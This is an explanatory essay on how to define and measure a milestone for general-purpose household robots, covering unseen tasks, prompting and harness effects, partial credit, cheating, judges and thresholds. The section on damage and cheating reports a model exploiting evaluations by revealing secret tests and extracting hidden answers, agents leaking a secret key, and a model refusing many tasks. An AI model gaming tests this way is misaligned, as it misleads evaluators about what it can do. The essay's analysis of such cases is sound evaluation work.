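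These checks matter most when a system is much better at familiar tasks than at new ones. Suppose a robot completes 90 percent of seen tasks and 60 percent of unseen ones. If a third of the supposedly unseen tasks in a test are actually familiar, it scores 70 percent (30 + 40). If two thirds are familiar, it scores 80 percent (60 + 20). The same robot could fall short of Wang He's threshold or reach the top of his range, depending on how well the tester checked that the tasks were new. When the training data is undisclosed, an outsider cannot tell which score is closest to the robot's true success rate on unseen tasks.

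### π0.7 and recombined skills

π0.7 comes close to those hypothetical numbers. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report that it often succeeds in more than 90 percent of attempts at seen tasks, and in 60 to 80 percent of attempts at unseen tasks or at tasks it had never performed on that particular robot. Much of the lower range overlaps with Wang He's 70 to 80 percent, more than two years before his date.

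The team's main claim is that π0.7 recombines skills it learned in different contexts. The team got it to scoop rice into a rice cooker, press the plunger of a coffee press, wipe headphones and spin a desk fan, though they had collected no data for any of these tasks. It also folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, succeeding in 80 percent of attempts, although all the folding data came from other robots, mostly much lighter ones. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6 percent of their attempts.

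Two further experiments support the idea of recombination. In the first, the team trained one version of the model without the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on the new short tasks, though both had the same amount of data. In the second experiment, the training data showed food being moved only from the fridge to the microwave, and the robot had to move it from the microwave to the fridge. It succeeded when a second model gave it pictures of what the scene should look like next. A robot that merely replayed its training could hardly have done this.

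Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too large for them to tell definitively whether these tasks were unseen. They didn't deliberately collect data for the tasks, but related skills may be present under another label or as part of some other job. After a test that involved cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, the researchers searched their data and found only two relevant episodes, according to BusinessGhana. In one, a different robot pushed an air fryer closed, and in the other, a third robot put a plastic bottle inside one. Neither episode shows how to cook a sweet potato, but both involve moves that the task requires.

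Ai and colleagues argue that it hardly matters in practice whether a behaviour is truly original or a combination of old parts, because a user who can ask for a new job and get it done without new data benefits either way. This seems right for a milestone about usefulness. Human cooks also use an unfamiliar air fryer by recombining things they already know. If the test strictly excluded anything resembling the training data, then the more household chores a company taught its robot, the fewer unseen chores would remain, until the test contained only odd chores that nobody needs done.

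The argument is weaker if the percentage is meant to predict success on other tasks. Two traces in the data evidently helped with air fryers, but there may be none for a pressure cooker. A robot's success rate on 10 new tasks is therefore a poor predictor of its success on the next 1,000 unless an outsider picked the 10 at random.

π0.7 didn't reach Wang He's milestone in April 2026. Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, there were few of them, and the 60 to 80 percent range covers new robots as well as new tasks. The phrase "never specifically trained" also omits the various kinds of help the robot received.

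### Help without training

Testers began to separate the forms of help when language models became good enough to attempt tasks without special preparation. Until the late 2010s, developers usually fine-tuned a model for each task, continuing its training on labelled examples of that task. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-2 on translation, summarising and other tasks without fine-tuning. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue the text. The results were often poor, but the work made this kind of testing, called zero-shot, a standard method.

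A year later, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper on GPT-3, distinguished zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot testing. The model's input contains no worked examples in zero-shot testing, one in one-shot testing and usually between 10 and 100 in few-shot testing. The weights stay the same in all three. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. If the threshold had been 70 percent, the model would have passed only with several examples.

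In August 2026, Wang He said that models for robots were at roughly the stage of GPT-2 and that by 2028 they would reach a level between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with much stronger zero-shot ability. The remark comes from 王 (2026), *银河通用王鹤：中国人形机器人出货量占全球80%以上，2028年将迎行业“ChatGPT时刻*, a report from the Beijing conference.

Even a system that works "from an instruction alone" can get a lot of help, because someone has to write the instruction. In an early trial with the air fryer, π0.7 succeeded 5 percent of the time. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, told reporters that it succeeded 95 percent of the time after about half an hour spent rewording the instructions. The robot's weights had not changed. An owner who had never heard of prompt engineering would have had a robot that nearly always failed, and that is the relevant result for a ChatGPT moment.

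π0.7's full prompt also contains settings that an owner never sees. The team tells the model how fast to work, and it bases this number on the length of earlier episodes of the same task. A truly new task has no earlier episodes, so somebody or something has to supply the number in another way. A tester should ask how the developer chose such settings, and whether it chose them separately for each test task.

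Longer tasks needed a human coach. Ai and colleagues write that just asking the robot to cook a sweet potato would not work, because the job has several stages and takes up to five minutes. A person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Press accounts, however, say that the robot made a passable attempt on its own. Because the coach does the planning, success with coaching shows that the robot can carry out steps, but not that it can work out which steps to take.

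The team then used the coaching sessions to train a separate model that gives π0.7 its step-by-step instructions. With this model in place of the coach, the robot did the tasks autonomously and about as well as before. This avoided the work of collecting new data on the robot's movements. But although the model that moves the arms did not change, this was still task-specific training, because the team trained another part of the system on data for the tasks on which they then tested it.

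### One demonstration or ten weight updates

A demonstration shows a robot details that are awkward to put into an instruction, such as where to grip a zip or how hard to turn a lid. In August 2026 Generalist AI reported that GEN-1.5 can learn from a single in-context demonstration, an example shown at test time without any change to the weights. A person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot tries the task immediately afterward.

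The company tested this on ten tasks. IoT Tech News (2026) lists them:

- taking money out of a purse
- twisting the lid off a jar
- folding paper
- stacking two cups
- sweeping up trash with a brush
- opening a book cover
- brushing a cube into a bowl
- turning a phone over
- unzipping a pencil pouch
- removing a vacuum pad

After one demonstration, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average. The company also trained the model on about 50 demonstrations of each task, five minutes of data in total. After ten weight updates, the average rose to 83 percent.

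These two results fall on either side of Wang He's range, so a judge must decide whether ten updates count as "specific training" before applying his milestone to GEN-1.5. After a single update on one minute of demonstrations, the model succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts at one task. Generalist AI argues that this single update is "no longer task-specific training in the conventional sense" and is closer to reminding the model of something it had nearly learned. The company doesn't make that claim about ten updates, but it notes that they change the weights by less than 0.15 percent, whereas earlier robot models often needed tens of thousands of updates for a new task.

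The size of the change in the weights is evidence about how the model learns, but it is a poor basis for a rule. A small change raised the success rate, which is what the milestone measures, by 24 percentage points. A rule based on size would also need a cut-off, and developers would design their methods to stay just under it. It is much easier to check whether the weights changed at all. By that standard, the 83 percent result involved task-specific training and the 59 percent result did not, though neither was zero-shot.

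In the GPT-3 paper, "few-shot" meant putting examples in the model's input without changing its weights, but Generalist AI also uses the term when the weights are updated ten times. A milestone written in 2020 that allowed "few-shot learning" in the GPT-3 sense would have excluded what Generalist AI now calls few-shot.

The ten tasks may not all have been unseen. Generalist AI says it didn't engineer them into the training data beforehand, but it also says it chose its prompts "without regard to the pretraining data distribution". The model had trained for over eight months on recordings of people working in homes, warehouses and factories, where opening jars and sweeping are common. One task may also have a closer precedent. The company had showcased its previous model, GEN-1, by having it service robot vacuums, so a judge would want to know whether data from that work had gone into GEN-1.5.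 The one-shot result is still just as useful to a customer, but 59 percent is the success rate on tasks the company hadn't deliberately put in the training data, which may still include many examples of some of them.

GEN-1, released in April 2026, shows how far ordinary fine-tuning can go. Generalist AI reported that with about an hour of robot data for each task, the model succeeded in 99 percent of attempts on average, compared with 64 percent for its previous model and 19 percent for a model with no earlier training. These averages match the results for the three tasks the company reports in full: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. This is impressive for repetitive jobs such as factory work, but it has no bearing on a milestone about unrehearsed tasks, because the model was trained on each task beforehand.

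### The software around the model

A developer can also improve a result by changing the harness, without touching the weights or the instruction. The harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, provides the clearest measurement of how much the harness matters. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

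OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, on the same hidden set of games and on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

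The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize accepts results from both harnesses on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, and people soon mixed them up. A widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged making the same comparison in its launch coverage. OpenAI had already shown in July how much Sol's performance depended on these settings. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard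 had got past the first.

The score that should count depends on what the harness contains. Remembering its own reasoning helps a model with nearly any long task, and customers use OpenAI's models with such features switched on. A harness that contained hints about the games would be different, because the developer would have solved part of the puzzle. The Provider Adapter looks much closer to a general-purpose harness. But OpenAI began looking into these settings when low scores on this benchmark puzzled it, which is a reason for caution. In Chollet's terms, the games were new to Astra, but its developers knew what kind of test they were preparing for.

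A later claim shows how hard this is for outsiders to judge. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says it reached 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent. This self-reported score is comparable with the official one only if both runs used the same hidden games and the harness contained nothing written for them.

Robots also have harnesses, although their makers seldom use the word. Generalist AI says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model, because many other components affect its performance. π0.7 can work with two additional models, one that plans its next steps and one that generates images of them. A milestone should therefore refer to the complete system a customer would receive, and the tester should test that system.

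### Further training by customers

Wang He never proposed eliminating further training. His August definition also requires that amateurs be able to adapt the model, and his company, Galbot, offers customers a way to do so. 王 describes the method, called WAM-TTT ("world action model, test-time training"). Customers film people doing the job where the robot will work, and the model trains on the recordings. Customers don't have to label the videos or steer the robot by remote control.

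The name "test-time training" could mislead a judge, but the method is still training because it uses data for the task at hand to change the model, as Generalist AI's ten updates do. If Galbot's robot reached 80 percent after a customer had filmed the work, it would meet the second half of Wang He's August definition, but it would still be unclear whether it met the first half.

Both abilities are worth measuring. A factory that needs one job done 10,000 times can justify filming it first, and may get more value from a robot that learns the job from a short video than from one that does everything moderately well. A household needs different things done every day, so it benefits more from zero-shot ability. Wang He similarly says that a model that can't work zero-shot in most settings cannot support wide use. The two abilities should be scored separately, and the score after training should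 be reported with how much data, time and expertise the training required.

### A form of words

The following text would fix both conditions for a household robot:

> The developer freezes the complete system, including all weights, software and standing instructions. An independent tester then draws tasks at random from the published task population, removes any that the developer deliberately collected training data for or used to adjust the system, and publishes the share of the population removed. Every attempt takes place in a home that supplied no training data for any part of the system, using that home's own objects. For each attempt, a person who has never operated the system gives one instruction in ordinary words. Nobody demonstrates the task, coaches the robot, rewords the instruction or changes a setting. No weights change until the test is over, and no memory carries over between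 attempts. Results obtained with a demonstration or after further training appear separately and do not count towards the threshold.

The text bans deliberate preparation for a task but allows incidental traces of the task in the training data, such as the two air fryer episodes, because no tester could rule them out. Robot companies that pay operators to perform named tasks can document fairly well that they didn't prepare for a test task, since they have records of what they asked for. This is harder for a company that records whatever people happen to do at work, and harder still for one that trains on internet videos. In those cases, most of the protection comes from freezing the system before anyone draws the tasks.

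The share of tasks removed from the test matters as much as the score. If a company has collected data for 70 percent of everyday tasks, the test covers only the other 30 percent, which are likely to be rarer and harder. The robot might then fail the milestone even though it does most of the housework well. The tester could also run the removed tasks and publish their success rate beside the official one. Buyers would then learn what the robot can do, and forecasters would learn whether it can do tasks nobody prepared it for.

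## Defining completion and what the percentage counts

A tester allows no further changes to a household robot, draws a task at random and asks for a glass of water. Ten minutes later the robot puts down a glass, but it has spilled a third of the water on the carpet. Whether this counts as a success depends on rules that the milestone's author should have written beforehand. The author also has to say how to combine hundreds of such verdicts into one percentage, because the same record of attempts can yield 60, 78 or 100 percent depending on the method.

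### Full and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 long jobs for computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer on someone's behalf. In one job, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds receipts in an email account and charges on a bank's website, responds to a new email that arrives halfway through, and submits the claim in an old web portal. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours.

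The team checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per job, which gives each job a score s between 0 and 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the checkpoints carry weights. Two different percentages then follow from the same scores. In the notation of *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark, they are, for N jobs:

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

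Binary = 100 × (number of jobs with s = 1) / N

If an agent scores 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on four jobs, its partial score is 75 percent and its binary score is 25 percent. The partial score would put it in the middle of Wang He's range, even though it finished only one of the four jobs.

In June 2026, the best system in the benchmark's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary score of 20.6 percent and a partial score of 54.8 percent in the same run. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6 percent for the new model. The headline figures, 20.6 and 72.6 percent, are 52 points apart, but 34 of those points come from the change of formula and 18 from everything else.

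"Everything else" includes differences in the benchmark as well as a better model. Astra's score comes from the August release and covers only the jobs that work without internet access, which are 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent*. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading.

OpenAI's table has no binary score for Astra, but other systems' scores give a rough idea of what it might be. The table below adds results from *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and from *OSWorld 2.0*, the leaderboard page of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark.

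| System | Binary score | Partial score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | *Qwen-CUA* |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 36.9% | 68.9% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 33.3% | 73.1% | Snorkel AI |
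| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |

Systems with roughly the same partial score as Astra finish about a third of the jobs. Astra may do better or worse than that, because a higher partial score doesn't always mean more finished jobs. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finishes markedly fewer jobs. When Opus 5 went from high to extra-high effort, its partial score rose but it finished fewer jobs.

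Yuan and colleagues added partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same score to an agent that does nothing and one that misses a final check. Partial credit helps engineers see whether they are getting closer. But an employee who asks an agent to file an expense claim gets no money if it gathers every receipt and never submits the form. A milestone about completed tasks should therefore count only full completion, with the partial score published beside it.

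Requiring full completion is only as sensible as the list of conditions. If one of 27 checkpoints concerns capital letters in a file name, the agent can fail even though any user would accept its work. Yuan and colleagues looked for such cases and loosened checks that penalised harmless differences in formatting. For the glass of water, the list can be short: there is enough to drink, the person can reach it, and the carpet is dry. A condition belongs on the list if the owner would complain about the robot missing it.

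### Time limits and help

Most agents complete more tasks when they are allowed more steps. OSWorld 2.0 limits the number of steps, each of which is one round of looking at the screen and acting. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completes 13.9 percent of the tasks with a 500-step limit, 13.0 percent with what appears to be the 300-step limit, and 4.6 percent with the 150-step limit. GPT-5.5 completes 13 percent at all three limits. Opus 4.7 is therefore narrowly ahead at 500 steps, but GPT-5.5 completes almost three times as many tasks at 150.

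People who live with a robot care more about minutes than steps. A reasonable time limit would be a fixed multiple of the time a person needs in the same home. If the multiple is three and a person takes 30 seconds to fetch a glass of water, the robot has 90 seconds. The milestone's definition could limit cost in the same way. Opus 4.8's best run on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per job, more than many people earn for 1.6 hours of work.

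Human help is harder to limit because developers rarely define it. Google said that when its AI agents wrote an operating system in an experiment, the final run needed no further guidance or corrections from a human. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out that the company didn't say what counted as human intervention. Its software could kill and restart agents that got stuck, but Google didn't report whether anyone restarted or approved anything by hand in the final run, or how many tries came before it.

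Some help, such as answering a question, is a normal part of making a request. If the owner has two coats and asks for "my coat", a good assistant asks which one. Yuan and colleagues allow for this with a simulated user, a program that answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. When a visa application lacked financial evidence, the weaker agents submitted it without asking. A household test could similarly let the owner tell the robot what she wants when it asks, but not how to do the job. Nobody would be allowed to touch the robot or steer it by remote control.

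A second AI system can also do part of the work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refuses many tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so when Vals AI, a company that tests models, evaluated it for the report *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), it had two older Claude models take over the refused tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work at the command line, the score was 85.0 percent with the substitutes' successes and 79.0 percent without them, so the system would meet an 80 percent threshold only if those successes counted. On SRE Bench, where the substitutes helped with three quarters of the tasks, excluding their successes lowered the score from 22.9 to 10.7 percent.

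For a milestone about the complete system, 85 percent is the right figure if customers get the same substitutes automatically, but 79 percent is better for a claim about Fable 5.1 itself. Help from a robot company's remote operators shouldn't count, even if every customer gets it, because the milestone is about what machines can do.

### Damage and cheating

An agent can finish a job and still leave its user worse off. In one OSWorld 2.0 job, an agent copied a software project to a shared site, as asked, along with a secret access key left in one of the files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task. Yuan and colleagues checked for such side effects on some of the jobs but report the results separately from completion, so neither published percentage reflects these side effects.

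A milestone for household robots should take damage into account when deciding whether a task was completed. An owner whose robot brings her water but breaks a vase would not call the errand a success. The milestone's author can list a few kinds of damage that turn any attempt into a failure, such as injury, breakage, a lasting stain or a door left unlocked, and report minor untidiness separately.

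Cheating raises a similar problem and can change a result far more. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

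| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

All three rows use the same model and the same attempts. The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model cheats on several of the longest tasks, how high the estimate goes depends on how those few attempts are scored. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

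The way cheating is counted would change a plain success rate less, but it could still decide whether a system reaches a milestone. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts, of which 70 succeed honestly, 15 succeed by cheating and 15 fail. It scores 70 percent if the cheats count as failures, 85 percent if they count as successes and 82 percent if the tester discards them (70 out of 85). Only the last two scores pass Wang Xingxing's threshold of 80 percent.

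METR's standard rule seems right for a milestone, because a system that cheats on a task hasn't completed it. The rule may understate the system's ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts is worse in one respect, because if the system cheats mostly on the hard tasks, the score will mostly reflect the easy ones. METR thinks the wording of the instructions influences how often models cheat, so the tester should state the forbidden shortcuts in advance and publish the number of cheating attempts.

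People will disagree about what counts as a forbidden shortcut. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, the agent bypassed the interface a human user would see, for example by pulling data directly from a web page's internal code. Yuan and colleagues treat this as a safety concern, but a user who only wanted a form filled in might consider it efficient. A robot that "cleans" a floor by sweeping the dirt under a rug is easier to judge, as long as someone checks under the rug.

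### Who judges

The person or program that checks the result makes mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed all the runs the models disagreed on and a sample of the rest.

The audit found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.4 to 22.0 percent. In 10.7 percent of the runs, the agent had completed the task but the checking program rejected its work. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. In another 4.7 percent, the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

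If the same rate of wrongly rejected work held for a robot that failed 25 percent of its attempts, its true success rate would be nearly 78 percent instead of 75. But Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so they can't say how often a checker passes bad work, and correcting for that would lower the figure. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, if a user asks for a walking route and the checker looks only at the stops along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route.

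Testers also need a rule for broken tasks. *RSIAgent* reports scores over 82 jobs and counts one that never started properly as zero, which lowers a system's score by at most 1.2 points. A tester could instead drop the job. The choice matters little as long as the tester makes it before seeing which systems benefit.

Yuan and colleagues use a language model to judge the parts that a program can't check, such as whether an email strikes the right tone. Its yes-or-no answers determine 11.5 percent of the total score. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested. Household chores leave fewer digital traces than office work, so human judges will probably have to decide most attempts. Two of them could watch each recording separately, without knowing which company built the robot, and a third could settle disagreements.

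### Success rate or coverage

After judging every attempt, a tester can still count different things, such as attempts or tasks. Yicai reports Wang He's figure of 70 to 80 percent as a share of attempts, and The Next Web as a share of tasks.

The success rate, written S in the formula for the task population, is the share of attempts that end in a completed task. Coverage is the share of tasks that a system completes at a stated reliability, where reliability is the success rate on one task over repeated attempts. With the same weights w and success rates p, it is

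C(r) = the total weight of the tasks for which p is at least r

A hypothetical robot attempts ten equally weighted tasks ten times each. It completes six of them every time, two of them seven times each, and the last two twice each, so it succeeds in 78 of 100 attempts (60 + 14 + 4). A second robot that completes every task 78 percent of the time has the same success rate.

| Measure | Uneven robot | All-rounder |
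|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 78% | 78% |
| Coverage at 80 percent reliability | 60% | 0% |
| Coverage at 70 percent reliability | 80% | 100% |
| Coverage at one success in ten | 100% | 100% |

The uneven robot "can do" 60, 80 or 100 percent of everyday tasks, depending on what "can do" means. Under the loosest definition, a company could claim full coverage by counting two tasks that the robot fails four times out of five. A robot with an overall success rate of 78 percent could have any coverage from 0 to 97.5 percent at 80 percent reliability. At the upper end, it would succeed exactly 80 percent of the time on 97.5 percent of tasks and always fail the rest.

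A coverage figure is one point on the curve of coverage against reliability, and the success rate is the area under the whole curve, from reliability 0 to 1. For the uneven robot, this area is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78.

Owners would probably prefer the uneven robot. After a few weeks they would know which six chores to leave to it, whereas the all-rounder might botch any of the ten. Coverage at a high reliability captures this advantage, and it matches what people usually mean when they say someone can cook or drive. It also takes more work to measure, because the tester has to repeat every task many times instead of trying many tasks once. An author who wants coverage has to state both the share of tasks and the reliability, but either version of Wang He's sentence gives only one number.

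### 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of environments

Wang Xingxing's double formula, which Ning reported in March 2026, counts places as well as tasks. The tester calculates the share of tasks the robot completes in each home, then counts the homes where that share is at least 80 percent. This rule and a simple average can rank robots very differently, as an example with three robots in five unfamiliar homes shows.

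| Tasks completed in each of the five homes | Average | Double formula |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 0% | 64% | passes |
| 79%, 79%, 79%, 79%, 79% | 79% | fails |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 79%, 79% | 91.6% | fails |

The robot in the first row passes even though it is useless to one family in five. The robot in the last row serves every family at least tolerably, but it fails because only three of the five homes reach the 80 percent threshold. With many homes, a robot could average almost 96 percent and still fail if it did everything perfectly in just under 80 percent of homes and fell slightly short of 80 percent in the others.

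These odd results come from using a cut-off twice. A cut-off treats 79 percent like zero and 80 percent like 100. Still, the rule is useful because each buyer lives in one home, and an average of 80 percent could come from robots that work perfectly in four homes and not at all in the fifth.

The wording could also mean that 80 percent of the tasks each have to work in 80 percent of the homes. Suppose there are five chores and five homes. The robot fails at everything in the fifth home and at one chore in each of the others, a different chore each time. It passes when counted by home, because it completes four of the five chores in four of the five homes, but it fails badly when counted by chore, because four of the five chores work in only three homes each. Families can use the count by home to judge whether a robot is likely to suit them, and the maker can use the count by chore to see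 which chores it can advertise.

Wang's requirement of 80 percent in *any* unfamiliar environment would rule out a robot that is useless in one home in five, but taken literally, it could also make a robot miss the milestone because of one very strange house. A combined test would be easier to defend. It would require an average success rate of 80 percent over all homes and at least 50 percent in nine homes out of ten. The first robot would fail both parts of this test. The second would rightly fail because its average is 79 percent, one point below the threshold. The third would pass both parts.

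### Several attempts at the same task

Developers of language models often give a system several tries at a task and report the results as pass@k or pass^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI established pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where automatic tests could pick a working program out of many. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly for every customer.

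If a system completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A tester who has recorded c successes in n attempts at a task can estimate pass@k and pass^k by considering k of those attempts drawn at random. The estimate of pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k succeeded, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate of pass^k is the probability that all of them did, C(c, k) / C(n, k). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a task that the robot completed 7 times out of 10, with k = 2, the estimates are 93 percent (1 − 3/45) and 47 percent (21/45). The benchmark's score on each measure is the average of the estimates over its tasks.

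If the success rates in the earlier example are exact, the uneven robot has a pass@4 of 92 percent and a pass^4 of 65 percent, while the all-rounder has 99.8 percent and 37 percent. Both robots succeed in 78 percent of single attempts, but the all-rounder is clearly better on pass@4 and the uneven robot is clearly better on pass^4.

OpenAI reports both a single-attempt score and a four-attempt score on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 55.9 percent chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96 percent within four, so it evidently kept failing at many of the same tasks. The gap between the two scores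 therefore helps indicate whether a system fails by chance or is consistently unable to do certain tasks.

Pass@k is a fair measure when failed attempts do little harm and someone can recognise the successful one, as with a program that comes with tests. It doesn't suit pouring wine, because each failure leaves a stain. For household tasks, the threshold should apply to the first attempt. A robot that drops a spoon and picks it up again within the time limit is still on that attempt, but if a person has to put the spoon back, the attempt has failed.

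A system may also generate many answers internally and submit one. Google noted in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that some published scores for xAI's Grok models came from a majority vote over 64 answers. This takes a lot of computation, but it counts as one attempt because the system chose its answer without knowing which one was right. That reasoning doesn't apply when the developer chooses a run after seeing the scores. According to Steel.dev, Google reported the best of three runs on OSWorld 2.0 for Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic reported an average over five runs for Claude Opus 5. Reporting the best of three tends to overstate a system's performance, because customers can't count on getting the best run.

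### Tasks made of several steps

Making breakfast might take five steps: boiling water, toasting bread, frying an egg, laying the table and serving. If a robot completes each step 80 percent of the time, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, it completes all five 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.328). To complete 80 percent of breakfasts, it would have to complete each step 95.6 percent of the time.

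Real failures are usually not independent, so simple multiplication can greatly underestimate how often a system completes long jobs. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a cleaned-up version of the original OSWorld. The median task in the original took a person about two minutes, and the median job in OSWorld 2.0 is about 48 times as long. If such a job were a chain of 48 independent short tasks, Opus 4.8 would finish about 0.02 percent of them, but it finishes 20.6 percent. A long job isn't just a string of short ones, and an agent that understands the first part is more likely to get the next part right.

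AI systems still complete a much smaller share of long tasks than of short ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 percent of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high. A milestone that doesn't specify task length therefore omits much of what makes its tasks difficult.

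A system that notices its mistakes can avoid most of this loss. If the robot making breakfast could detect every failed step and retry it once with the same 80 percent chance of success, each step would succeed 96 percent of the time and the whole breakfast 82 percent. This only works for mistakes that can be undone, such as failing to boil the water, and not for ones like burning an egg. Yuan and colleagues found that computer-use agents did little of this, spending less than 7 percent of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors.

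## Choosing the percentage

Wang He asks for 70 to 80 percent and Wang Xingxing usually for 80, but neither explains in the quoted statements why the number shouldn't be 60 or 95. A threshold can be based on the success rate that makes a system worth using, how well people do the same tasks, what a test can measure, or the harm a wrong verdict would do, and these approaches give very different numbers.

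### When a robot becomes worth using

Suppose an owner asks a robot to do a job. A success is worth v to her, a failure costs her c, and supervising the attempt costs her s whether or not it works. All three have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes of her time. If the robot succeeds with probability p, her average gain per attempt is

pv − (1 − p)c − s

This is positive when p(v + c) is greater than c + s, so the break-even success rate is

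p = (c + s) / (v + c)

If a success is worth 10 and supervision costs 1, the break-even rate rises with the cost of a failure:

| Cost of a failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 35 | 80% |
| 50 | 85% |
| 890 | 99% |

With these illustrative values, Wang He's range suits jobs where a failure does 2 to 3.5 times as much harm as a success does good.

A chatbot's failures often do little harm. Someone who asks for a birthday poem and gets a bad one has lost a few seconds and can ask again, so a chatbot can be worth using for poems even if it fails most of the time. A wrong drug dose is far more harmful, especially if the user doesn't notice the mistake. A home robot handles things that can break, spill or burn, and trying again doesn't undo the damage. A success rate high enough to make a chatbot popular could therefore be too low for a useful home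 robot, which is a problem for any milestone whose percentage is based on chatbots.

Rare accidents can dominate the average cost of failure. If 19 failures out of 20 cost 2 each and the twentieth floods the kitchen at a cost of 500, the average failure costs 26.9 and the break-even rate is 76 percent, compared with 25 percent without the flood. A company could make such a robot useful by preventing floods, even if the robot completed no more tasks than before. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, the best current model completed only 64 percent of tasks safely on ResponsibleRobotBench, a benchmark that adds dangers such as fire, chemicals and electrical faults.

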